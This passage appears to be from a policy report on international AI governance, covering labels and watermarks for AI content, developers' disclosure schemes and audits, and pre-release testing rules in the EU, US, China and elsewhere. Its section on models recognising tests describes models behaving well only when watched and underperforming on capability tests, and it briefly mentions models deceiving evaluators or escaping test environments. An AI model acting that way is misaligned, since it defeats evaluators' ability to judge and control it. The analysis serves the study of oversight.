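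These figures assume each token is an independent draw, but writing repeats phrases. A phrase that scores high by chance can recur several times in the same essay and inflate its score. A detector that counts each repeated phrase only once avoids much of this problem.

Because text detection is less reliable, the EU code lets providers restrict access to their text detectors, for now, to verified experts such as authorities, researchers, journalists and fact-checkers. Teachers are not obviously among these experts, so the expectation reported by Infostart, that students who hand in chatbot essays are now much more likely to be caught, may be premature. Infostart also notes that rewriting or translating a text can destroy the pattern.

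For images and video, lost metadata is the bigger problem. Mondaq notes that metadata can disappear when people copy, reformat or re-upload a file, so the code also requires a watermark. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight social media platforms with the C2PA metadata its developer had attached. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the video's description.

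A missing mark proves very little, because the file may come from a camera, from a generator that doesn't add marks, or from a platform that removed them. Someone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model can also switch the marking off. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) explains that open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50. But the provider's legal duty does not stop a private user from changing the software.

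Marking works best on content that ordinary users make with popular products, because they rarely have a reason to remove the mark. This could cover a large share of AI content. Marking is much weaker against determined propagandists, who could find it easier to fool a public that expects every fake to carry a label.

### Incompatible national schemes

A company that sells an image generator in several countries may need to put several marks in each file. The EU code calls for signed metadata and a watermark. China requires its own provider codes and often a visible label. India requires a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier.

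One file can hold all of these, so the laws don't truly conflict. But a platform in Shanghai that looks only for the Chinese fields may miss a valid European mark, and a European platform may miss a Chinese one. A viewer in a third country could then see a warning on one site and nothing on another.

Even companies that follow the same code don't yet share a detector. IPTC notes that fact-checkers have to upload a suspicious file to each provider's tool separately. Signatories to the EU code must fix this by 2 February 2027, either with a common system that sends each query to the right detector or with a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to try. A signpost would also reduce false alarms, because a checker would not have to try every detector.

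Some companies are moving towards a common format without waiting for governments. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on these tools. This helps with compatibility but could leave much of the world dependent on one company's watermark. China is unlikely to accept this for its own platforms, and the United States would not want to depend on a Chinese watermark.

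Governments could publish the format of their metadata fields and agree that platforms should recognise one another's marks, without having to choose a single watermark. Like other compatibility standards, such an agreement would largely sustain itself. A watermark's secret key is harder to share, because someone who has it can more easily forge or remove the mark. A foreign government could instead send a file to the provider's detection service and receive only the result.

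### What labels do to the people who see them

Legislators hope that people who know something came from an AI will judge it more accurately. Experiments support this only in part.

In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from either an AI or a human. An AI that did not identify itself sold as much as skilled human staff. When it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent. Customers became curt and thought the AI was less knowledgeable, although its abilities had not changed.

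The experiment shows that interaction disclosure can change behaviour, and why a company might prefer to avoid it. It doesn't show that the customers made better decisions, and if the loan was a good one, some of them lost out. The experiment also predates modern chatbots, and people may since have become much more comfortable talking to machines.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) found in nine studies with 6,282 participants that people rated the same kind of supportive reply as more empathetic when they believed a human had written it. A companion app that hides that it is an AI may therefore comfort users more, but that comfort would depend on deceiving them.

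Labels on political arguments seem to have much less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95 per cent of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds.

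The two results are compatible. Customers could hang up once they learned a machine was calling, while the survey participants had agreed to read the message. A label may have more effect on whether people listen than on how they weigh an argument. If so, disclosure offers some protection against unwanted AI callers but not much against a persuasive AI-written article.

A deepfake can influence people even when they know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky report three experiments in which people watched a video of someone apparently confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, even after they were specifically warned that it was a deepfake and believed the warning. Each experiment had only a few hundred participants, but the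 finding fits older research on how false information continues to influence people after it is corrected.

Labels can also make people doubt true information. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2024) tested labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Many participants assumed that an AI had written the whole article without supervision.

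A rule that labels every AI-assisted text could therefore damage trust in accurate reporting. The EU's exemption for text under human editorial control reduces this risk. It also creates a loophole if editors approve articles they have barely read, although the Commission has said that a superficial check is not enough.

Missing labels can mislead too. In one experiment in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested warnings on false news with 1,568 people. Participants were willing to share about 30 per cent of false headlines when none carried a warning. When some did, participants were willing to share about 36 per cent of the unmarked false ones, apparently because they assumed somebody had checked them. The warnings said "false" rather than "AI-generated", so the result may not apply exactly to AI labels, but it is a good reason not to promise the public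 that all AI output will be labelled.

The wording of a label also matters. In *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?*, Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2023) asked about 5,000 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China what different labels meant to them. Participants linked "AI generated" to how content was made, whether or not it was misleading, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" to misleading content. The results were fairly consistent across the five countries, which is encouraging for a common international label.

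There are reasons for disclosure besides these effects. People may want to know whether they are talking to a human, just as they want to know who is asking for their vote, whatever they then decide. Content marks also help journalists and courts trace a file, even when the marks don't change viewers' minds. But governments that adopt labels as their main defence against AI propaganda will probably be disappointed.

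### Does agreement come easily because the measure asks little?

Disclosure meets most of the conditions for rivals to accept a measure. A label doesn't slow a country's AI research or reveal a model's weights. Each side can check the other's public products, and most major governments other than the US federal government already have similar laws. Each side also benefits if foreign deepfakes carry a readable mark.

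Companies' behaviour suggests that they, too, find disclosure relatively easy to accept. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign the EU's 2025 code for general-purpose AI models, which also covers safety, and claimed that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". A year later, Meta signed the code on AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026) said in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that this continued work the company had been doing since February 2024.

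The content code had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026 (European Commission, 2026), including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. Their signatures are weak evidence that they gave anything up. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code adds no obligations beyond those in the AI Act, so a company that refused to sign would still have to mark its output.

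The measure would place a demand on companies. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had developed a watermark for ChatGPT's text but had not released it. In a company survey, nearly 30 per cent of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival product didn't. Each company had a reason to wait for the others, so voluntary promises were unlikely to produce marked text. A rule that covers all of them removes much of the disadvantage of going first.

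The laws have also changed what companies do. Anthropic set out its plans for marking Claude's text as the European duty took effect, and Chinese developers and platforms added labels and detection tools when China's did. These binding laws have done more to change plans than the UN resolution of 2024 has.

An international agreement would add little if it only repeated these laws. It could do more by getting platforms to preserve marks from other countries, which few governments require now and none can arrange alone. It could also help countries that have no labelling law and little influence over foreign platforms, but the detectors would have to work in their languages and be free for their journalists and election officials to use.

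The United States is the country least certain to take part. It has no federal equivalent of California's laws, and President Trump has rejected global control of AI. But American companies have already built marking into their products for Europe, so a modest standard would add little cost. The administration would more readily accept a technical standard for readable marks than a treaty on what people may publish.

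Governments are most likely to agree broadly on telling people when they are interacting with an AI and on marking realistic AI-generated images, sound and video. Text watermarks are less ready for a common rule because editing weakens them and mistaking a person's own writing for AI output can ruin their reputation. Any requirement to identify users would lose the support of governments that see labels as consumer protection and don't want them used to track speech.

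## What developers disclose about their models

Developers describe what they trained a model on and which dangers they tested for in separate documents, not in the labels on a chatbot's answers. A growing number of governments require these documents.

### Four documents and three readers

A developer can be asked for four main documents:

- A safety framework states which severe risks the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. It applies to all the company's most capable models.
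- A model card describes one model, including its intended uses, its limits and a summary of its tests. Some companies call it a system card when it also covers the filters and other software around the model.
- A training-data summary lists the main sources of the text, images and other material from which the model learned.
- Full test results give the tasks, the number of attempts, the scores and the safeguards that were switched on at the time.

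Developers may disclose information to the public, a regulator or an outside evaluator, and each needs a different amount of detail. Suppose a developer runs an uplift study on biological risk. Fifty volunteers with some training in biology try to plan the production of a dangerous virus with the model's help, and another 50 try with only a search engine. Fifteen people in the first group produce a workable plan, compared with five in the second.

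The company could tell the public that the model tripled the success rate, that this exceeded the company's limit, and that the company therefore added safeguards. That is enough for a customer or a journalist to ask why a competitor reported nothing similar. A regulator judging the safeguards also needs to know which steps the model helped with and which tricks still get past the filters. An outside evaluator repeating the study needs the tasks, the scoring guide and access to the model without its safeguards.

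Publishing everything an evaluator needs would give would-be attackers a list of the steps at which amateurs usually fail. But if a developer reported only that its model was "low risk", nobody could tell whether the model was safe or the test was weak.

### Six disclosure schemes

Twenty companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit. They promised that by the Paris summit in February 2025 they would publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable. They may leave out details that would increase the risk or reveal too much commercial information, but they should share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Three signatories are Chinese: MiniMax, 01.AI and, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes, Zhipu AI.

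The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 group of wealthy democracies began in 2023, produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. Companies report on these actions by answering a questionnaire, which the OECD (2026) revised on 28 May 2026. The new version has different questions for companies that build models, those that build applications and those that only use AI. The OECD publishes the answers and invites companies to update them every year.

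Uptake has been uneven. The first round in 2025 produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* still counted 25 reporting organisations in May 2026. More than 50 organisations have pledged to use the new version of the framework, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator. Anthropic and Google had backed the first version but were not on the launch list for the second, and neither was any leading Chinese developer. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders' texts in June did not mention the process.

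The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, like its code on AI-generated content, is a voluntary way to meet legal duties. Its transparency chapter has a standard form covering the model's design, training process, data, computing power and energy use. Companies send the relevant parts to regulators on request and to businesses that build on the model, but they don't have to publish the form. The AI Act separately requires them to publish a summary of the training data.

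California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely much more on publication. Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. RAISE originally went further, but New York's legislators brought it close to the Californian law before its start date of 1 January 2027.

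In China, developers disclose information mainly to the regulator. A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must submit a safety assessment and file its algorithm. The national technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of them. The standard also bars companies from using a data source if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. Most of the risks it lists concern content, such as subversion and discrimination, whereas the American laws focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The public sees little more than the names of the services and companies that have passed.

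| Scheme | What the developer discloses | Main reader | What follows from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Safety framework and how the company applies it | Public, with more detail for trusted bodies | Bad publicity |
| Hiroshima framework | Answers about risk management and related practices | Public | No penalty |
| EU code, transparency chapter | Design, training, data, computing power and energy use | Regulators and businesses that use the model | Under the AI Act, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
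| California, SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Public, with summaries of risks from internal use for a state agency | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Public and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's filing system | Safety assessment, data sources, test questions and blocked keywords | Regulator | No lawful public launch |

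Failing to disclose information has the most serious consequences in China, where a company needs the regulator's approval before it can launch a model. But the Chinese rules don't apply to a model that a company never offers to the public in China, even if the company uses it heavily internally. California asks large developers about this kind of internal use.

### What companies actually publish

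*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed measurement of what developers disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items, from the sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Companies could then submit corrections, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

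The average score in 2025 was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average fell partly because the researchers made the test harder, replacing or altering all but nine of the items, and because only seven companies prepared their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. Some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

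Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. Zhipu AI did not reply to the researchers' invitation, and Baidu and 01.AI declined it, as did Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. The scores by topic are more revealing than the totals:

| Company | Design of the model | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
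| Alibaba | 75% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 75% | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | 75% | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| Google | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Average of all 13 | 38% | 26% | 32% | 37% |

Alibaba and DeepSeek disclosed far more than OpenAI or Google about how their models work, but less than OpenAI or Anthropic about the risks. Meta's disclosures were almost the same as those of the two Chinese companies. All three released open-weight models, so the difference probably depends more on how a company releases its models than on its nationality. The scores behind these comparisons are for the flagship models of May 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

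Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat the risk tests. Companies can use good capability scores to sell a model, whereas publishing a risk could help someone sue them.

### Audits of the Seoul promises

Signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework, but eight of the 20 had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight were all three Chinese signatories and five companies from elsewhere. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was working on a plan for existential risk.

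A published safety framework may still disclose very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI assessed the 12 frameworks published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. They found low scores and commitments so vague that outsiders often couldn't determine whether a company had kept them. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since they took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

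Two other sets of ratings are similarly low. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the best company in SaferAI's ratings scored 34 per cent. It also cites the Midas Project's tracker of the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic received a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse.

The most recent grades, from July 2026, cover safety practices as well as disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies in six areas with the help of an independent panel. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4, a C+, while xAI (0.65) and DeepSeek (0.47) failed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. France's Mistral also failed. Z.ai and Alibaba placed in the middle, behind Meta but ahead of xAI.

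The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so its choice of what to grade is not neutral. Its graders also depend on public information and on what companies choose to tell them, so a careful company that publishes little could receive the same grade as a careless one. Still, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments, a finding that doesn't depend on the grades. Companies can change these commitments because they wrote them themselves.

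### Trade secrets, attackers and paperwork

Companies object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. This is a serious concern for training methods and the exact mix of data, which competitors could copy, but a less convincing reason to disclose nothing. Across most large topics in the transparency index, at least one company scored zero and another scored 90 per cent or more, so very different levels of disclosure are commercially possible. IBM is an imperfect example for the others to follow. It sells mainly to businesses and put the cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, so it has less to lose than a company at the frontier.

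Developers also keep some data secret for reasons unrelated to competition. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from disclosing what they trained on. A rule could let companies keep trade secrets without protecting them from claims by the people whose work they used.

SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. This is much better than an unexplained gap, but readers still have to trust the company's reasons unless an official can inspect the original.

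The second objection is that disclosure helps attackers, which is clearly true of some details. Companies can address this by giving different readers different versions, as in the biological example. They can also describe a defence in general terms without weakening it. Eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not disclosing other items.

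Tiered access is risky because a regulator that holds every developer's most sensitive test results becomes an attractive target for spies, and many governments couldn't protect or even understand those results. American developers would be very unlikely to send theirs to the Chinese government, and Chinese developers have the same reason to withhold theirs from the US government. The public version matters most for rival governments because it may be the only one they both see.

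The objection that disclosure produces paperwork without making models safer is harder to answer. The audits show that a company can publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing. Legal enforcement could make this worse, because a law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework, as SB 53 does, gives the company a reason to keep its promises vague.

Supporters reply that standard questions make vague answers easier to spot. If every developer must state its threshold for biological risk, customers, investors and journalists can see which ones leave the answer blank and ask about it. Some evidence suggests that asking increases disclosure. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their model weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Some companies later disclosed their security measures for the first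 time in response to questions for the transparency index. The two groups of companies were not the same, so comparing them does not measure improvement.

Nobody has shown that such disclosures lead to fewer accidents. They can help catch a company that contradicts itself, but only if somebody checks. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have committed to outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Without such a review, a well-written framework is weak evidence that a model is safe.

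### Could one report serve several governments?

The Western schemes already have a common core. CSIS compared nine of them, among them SB 53, RAISE, the Seoul commitments and the safety chapter of the EU code. All nine include a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks and some form of publication. All but one, a proposal from Anthropic, also cover security. In June 2026 two members of the US Congress, one from each party, released a draft federal law built on the same elements. It would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

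The schemes differ more on which models and risks they cover. The main American duties apply to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵, a tenth as many, and the EU can add smaller models. Models between the two thresholds therefore face the strictest duties in Europe but fall outside both state laws. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, as of May 2026, that only three models, none of them Chinese, were above the American threshold and about fifteen were between the two.

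Computing power is among the things developers disclose least. In the transparency index, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much they used for the final training run. A common report should include that figure, at least for regulators, because without it outsiders can't tell which rules apply to a developer.

The American laws also cover fewer kinds of harm. SB 53 covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The EU rules also cover dangers such as mass manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. A developer could address both with one core report and a European annex, which would be much less work than two separate reports.

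The core could include the model's name, version and release date, its intended uses, the severe risks considered, a summary of the tests and results, the safeguards, and the role outsiders played. A company that wrote this for California could probably reuse most of it for the Hiroshima questionnaire and the Seoul commitments. The EU's form would still require technical details about training that few companies want to publish, so companies would send those to the regulator separately.

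China's filing system shares some fields with this core, including the service's identity, safeguards and test results. But the tests address mostly different dangers, and the filing stays with the regulator, so one report could not replace both a Chinese filing and a Californian one. A company such as Alibaba could still publish the core report abroad while filing at home as it does now. It would have to add tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, on which it disclosed nothing in the transparency index.

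Governments could therefore agree on the headings of a short public report more easily than on a shared regulator or a common list of risks. China would not have to make its filings public, and American companies could reuse what California already requires them to publish. The headings would have to be specific, requiring a threshold and a result for each severe risk, because general headings would let companies write more frameworks like those Stelling and colleagues rated poorly.

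## What developers must do before releasing a model

A public report with a threshold and a result for each severe risk is worth little if the tests behind it were poor.

Companies and governments divide pre-release mitigation up differently, but it usually has seven steps:

1. The developer names the severe risks. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control are on most lists.
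2. It sets a capability threshold for each risk, which is a level of dangerous ability at which it must add safeguards or hold the model back.
3. It tests the model with the safeguards switched off, because filters could hide what the model is able to do.
4. If the model reaches a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter the answers or check who its customers are.
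5. It tests the safeguards by having people try to get past them.
6. It judges how much risk remains.
7. It releases the model to everyone, to selected customers or to nobody.

The second and third steps are less mechanical than they sound, because a test often can't settle whether a model has reached a threshold. In the invented study of biological risk, 15 of 50 volunteers produced a workable plan with a model's help, and 5 of 50 did so without it. The model raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, but with groups that small the 95 per cent margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from 5 to 35 points.

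If the company's threshold is a rise of 15 points, a cautious developer would treat it as crossed, while a hurried one could say this is unproven. Testing groups of 200 would narrow the range only to between 12 and 28, which still includes 15. A useful rule therefore has to state what a developer must do when the result is unclear.

### One model's path to a restricted release

Anthropic's model Mythos, which appeared in April 2026, went through a version of these steps, with cyberattacks as the risk. According to CSIS, Mythos could reportedly find thousands of weaknesses in major operating systems without human help, an ability that voluntary frameworks were not designed to anticipate. So the second step was partly missing when Anthropic needed it.

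Anthropic's main safeguard was to keep Mythos from the public and give it only to a small group of partners, including banks and large technology companies. Fortune (2026) reported that it had added another 150 organisations by 2 June. Partners can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have a comparable model. But each new partner adds people who could misuse the model or lose control of an account, so expanding access changes the remaining risk even if the model stays the same.

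CSIS considers the decision consistent with the Seoul commitments, in which companies pledged to hold back models that pose unacceptable risks. But no authority could have forced Anthropic to make it, and another company might have released the same model for commercial reasons. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models in the state, but the final law doesn't include that provision.

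### What a clean test can show

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and the safeguards block them all. If the safeguards failed 1 per cent of the time, the chance of blocking all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 per cent. The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show that.

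At a failure rate of 1 per cent, 10,000 similar attempts by real attackers would succeed about 100 times. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound after a clean test is 3 divided by the number of attempts:

| Attempts without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The amount of testing a model needs before release depends on how much harm a failure could do. A hundred failures would be tolerable if each produced only mildly offensive text, but if a single one could help someone make a biological weapon, 300 test attempts without a failure are nowhere near enough. Human testers can't easily make 30,000 attempts.

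The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what attackers will do. If the testers tried 30 versions of each of ten tricks, and all versions of a trick tend to succeed or fail together, the number of independent attempts is closer to ten than 300. The upper bound is then about 26 per cent. Attackers can also invent a new trick and share it, after which the old failure rate no longer applies.

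Developers can add a second layer of protection, such as a program that watches for suspicious accounts. If it caught nine out of ten of the attacks that got past the filters, 100 successful attacks would fall to 10. But a single trick, such as disguising a request, may get past both the filters and the monitor, and the second layer would then stop far fewer attacks. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which CSIS cites, warns that skilled attackers can often get past current safeguards.

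Test results can also become outdated. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that developers update their models after release and that users discover abilities nobody had tested. It also describes AI tests in the United States and China as immature and mostly unstandardised. Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier models are exposing the limits of current testing.

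### When a model recognises the test

Clean test runs are even weaker evidence if a model behaves differently under test. If a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well when it does, 240 of 300 clean runs provide no evidence of how it would behave with a real user. The other 60 give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 5 per cent, or 500 failures in 10,000 uses. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean runs can provide an upper bound.

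A model that recognizes it is being tested can also distort the earlier test of what it can do. If it performs below its ability on a hacking test, it might appear to be under the threshold, and the developer would then have no reason to add safeguards. This error is more serious than an inflated safety score because it ends the procedure at the third step.

Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary use, or search for internal activity that appears when a model recognises a test. Neither method is yet reliable enough to rule the problem out, which is a reason to treat a clean result as one piece of evidence and to keep monitoring the model after release.

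The Singapore Consensus lists this problem among its priorities. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 also lists as risks models that deceive their evaluators, improve themselves or break out of test environments.

### What governments require

| Measure | What it covers before release | Who tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluating the most capable general-purpose models, reducing their risks and securing them | Developer, with or without outsiders | Binding |
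| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Detailed ways to meet those duties | Developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Voluntary to sign |
| China's generative AI measures | Security assessment and filing for certain public services | Developer, with checks by the regulator | Binding |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Advice on severe risks, including loss of control | Developer | Voluntary |
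| US Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' government access to certain models | Federal agencies | Voluntary |
| US testing agreements | Government access to new models from five companies | A centre in the Commerce Department | Voluntary |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Developer and auditor | Voluntary |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of very large models | Developer | Binding, with a grace period for fines |

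The AI Act states its duties broadly, and the code of practice supplies the detail. Companies that sign the code have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and may not go ahead if it isn't. They must also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find suitable experts. CSIS reports that industry thought this went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the code, objected to letting companies "grade their own homework".

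A developer in Europe doesn't need official approval before releasing a model, though the European Commission can later demand that the developer restrict or withdraw it. In China, some public services need the regulator's approval first. But because the Chinese tests deal mostly with content, a model could pass them and still be good at helping hackers.

The Chinese government could extend the procedure fairly easily. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that a review system built to control content can be adapted to restrict models for safety reasons. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, reports that China has already sent officials into AI laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. For now, though, Framework 3.0 is guidance from a standards committee, so a Chinese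 developer does not break the law merely by ignoring its advice on self-improving models.

South Korea's law is closer to the American and European idea of severe risk. It covers risks throughout a model's life, so developers must do more than test before release. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) explains that the law and its decree apply to models based on computing power, capability and effect on society, with about 10²⁶ training operations as a reference point.

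### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the American order on 2 June 2026. The White House had postponed the signing from 21 May because of fears that the text would harm American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final version gives the government up to 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the original draft.

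The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals with the cyber abilities of AI models. Agencies were to develop classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access and help it choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

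The order places the 30-day period before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which may happen well before the public can use it. Many summaries instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release. The order also rules out reading this section as permission for a compulsory licence or other clearance for new models.

*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, identifies three ways dangerous models could escape review: a major developer might refuse to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review period might be too short. It also warns that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers.

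Outsiders can't judge how serious these gaps are, because the government hasn't published the framework that puts the order into practice. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported on 4 August that only selected companies would see it. CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), reported that it was still secret in September, and it remained so in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

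That last question matters for any international agreement. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on access to American models, and a secret American rule could restrict that access without the British government knowing the terms. Other countries also can't adopt a threshold based on classified benchmarks they can't see. There are good reasons to keep the questions in a hacking test secret, but it is harder to see why the list of duties that companies accept must be secret too.

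Commentators dispute whether the scheme is truly voluntary. Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system, and MacCarthy makes the same criticism of American export controls, arguing that officials use them to decide who may have a model. The order's promise not to create a licence does not cover export controls. Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm, thinks a model that the NSA designates for its cyber ability is a strong candidate for such controls.

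The government used this power ten days after the order. On 12 June, CSIS reports, it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Washington can therefore restrict a model even though its testing scheme is voluntary. But the directive applied only to particular models and didn't require every developer to run the same tests. It may also make companies less willing to volunteer, since showing a powerful model to the NSA could lead to losing foreign customers.

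### Testing agreements and the White House accord

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has separate agreements with developers to test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed too. These agreements give government scientists access to models that they could not otherwise examine. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the first two agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for informing the public about the tests.

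CAISI also has little money for the job. Delo puts its annual budget at $15 million and cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American developers in 2025. If CAISI spent its whole budget on testing these models, it would have about $250,000 for each. Britain's institute has almost six times as much money, though British developers produced only one model on the list. CAISI doesn't need to test all 59, but a serious study of one frontier model can take specialists in several fields and a lot of computing time.

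The White House accord of 29 September relies mainly on the companies that signed it. In December, officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By the end of January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

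The planned controls include monitoring models to keep them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. This addresses a real danger, and an auditor could reveal controls that are written down but not carried out. But the published milestones set no common threshold and no test that a model must pass before release. Delo adds that the accord commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems without requiring them to tell a regulator. An auditor hired by the company, whose findings may stay private, offers weaker protection than an evaluator who reports to a public body.

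### Two claims of convergence

CSIS calls the measures common to the nine documents it compared "an emerging global baseline," though the sample is less global than that phrase suggests. The comparison covers developments up to June 2026 and records differences as well as common features.

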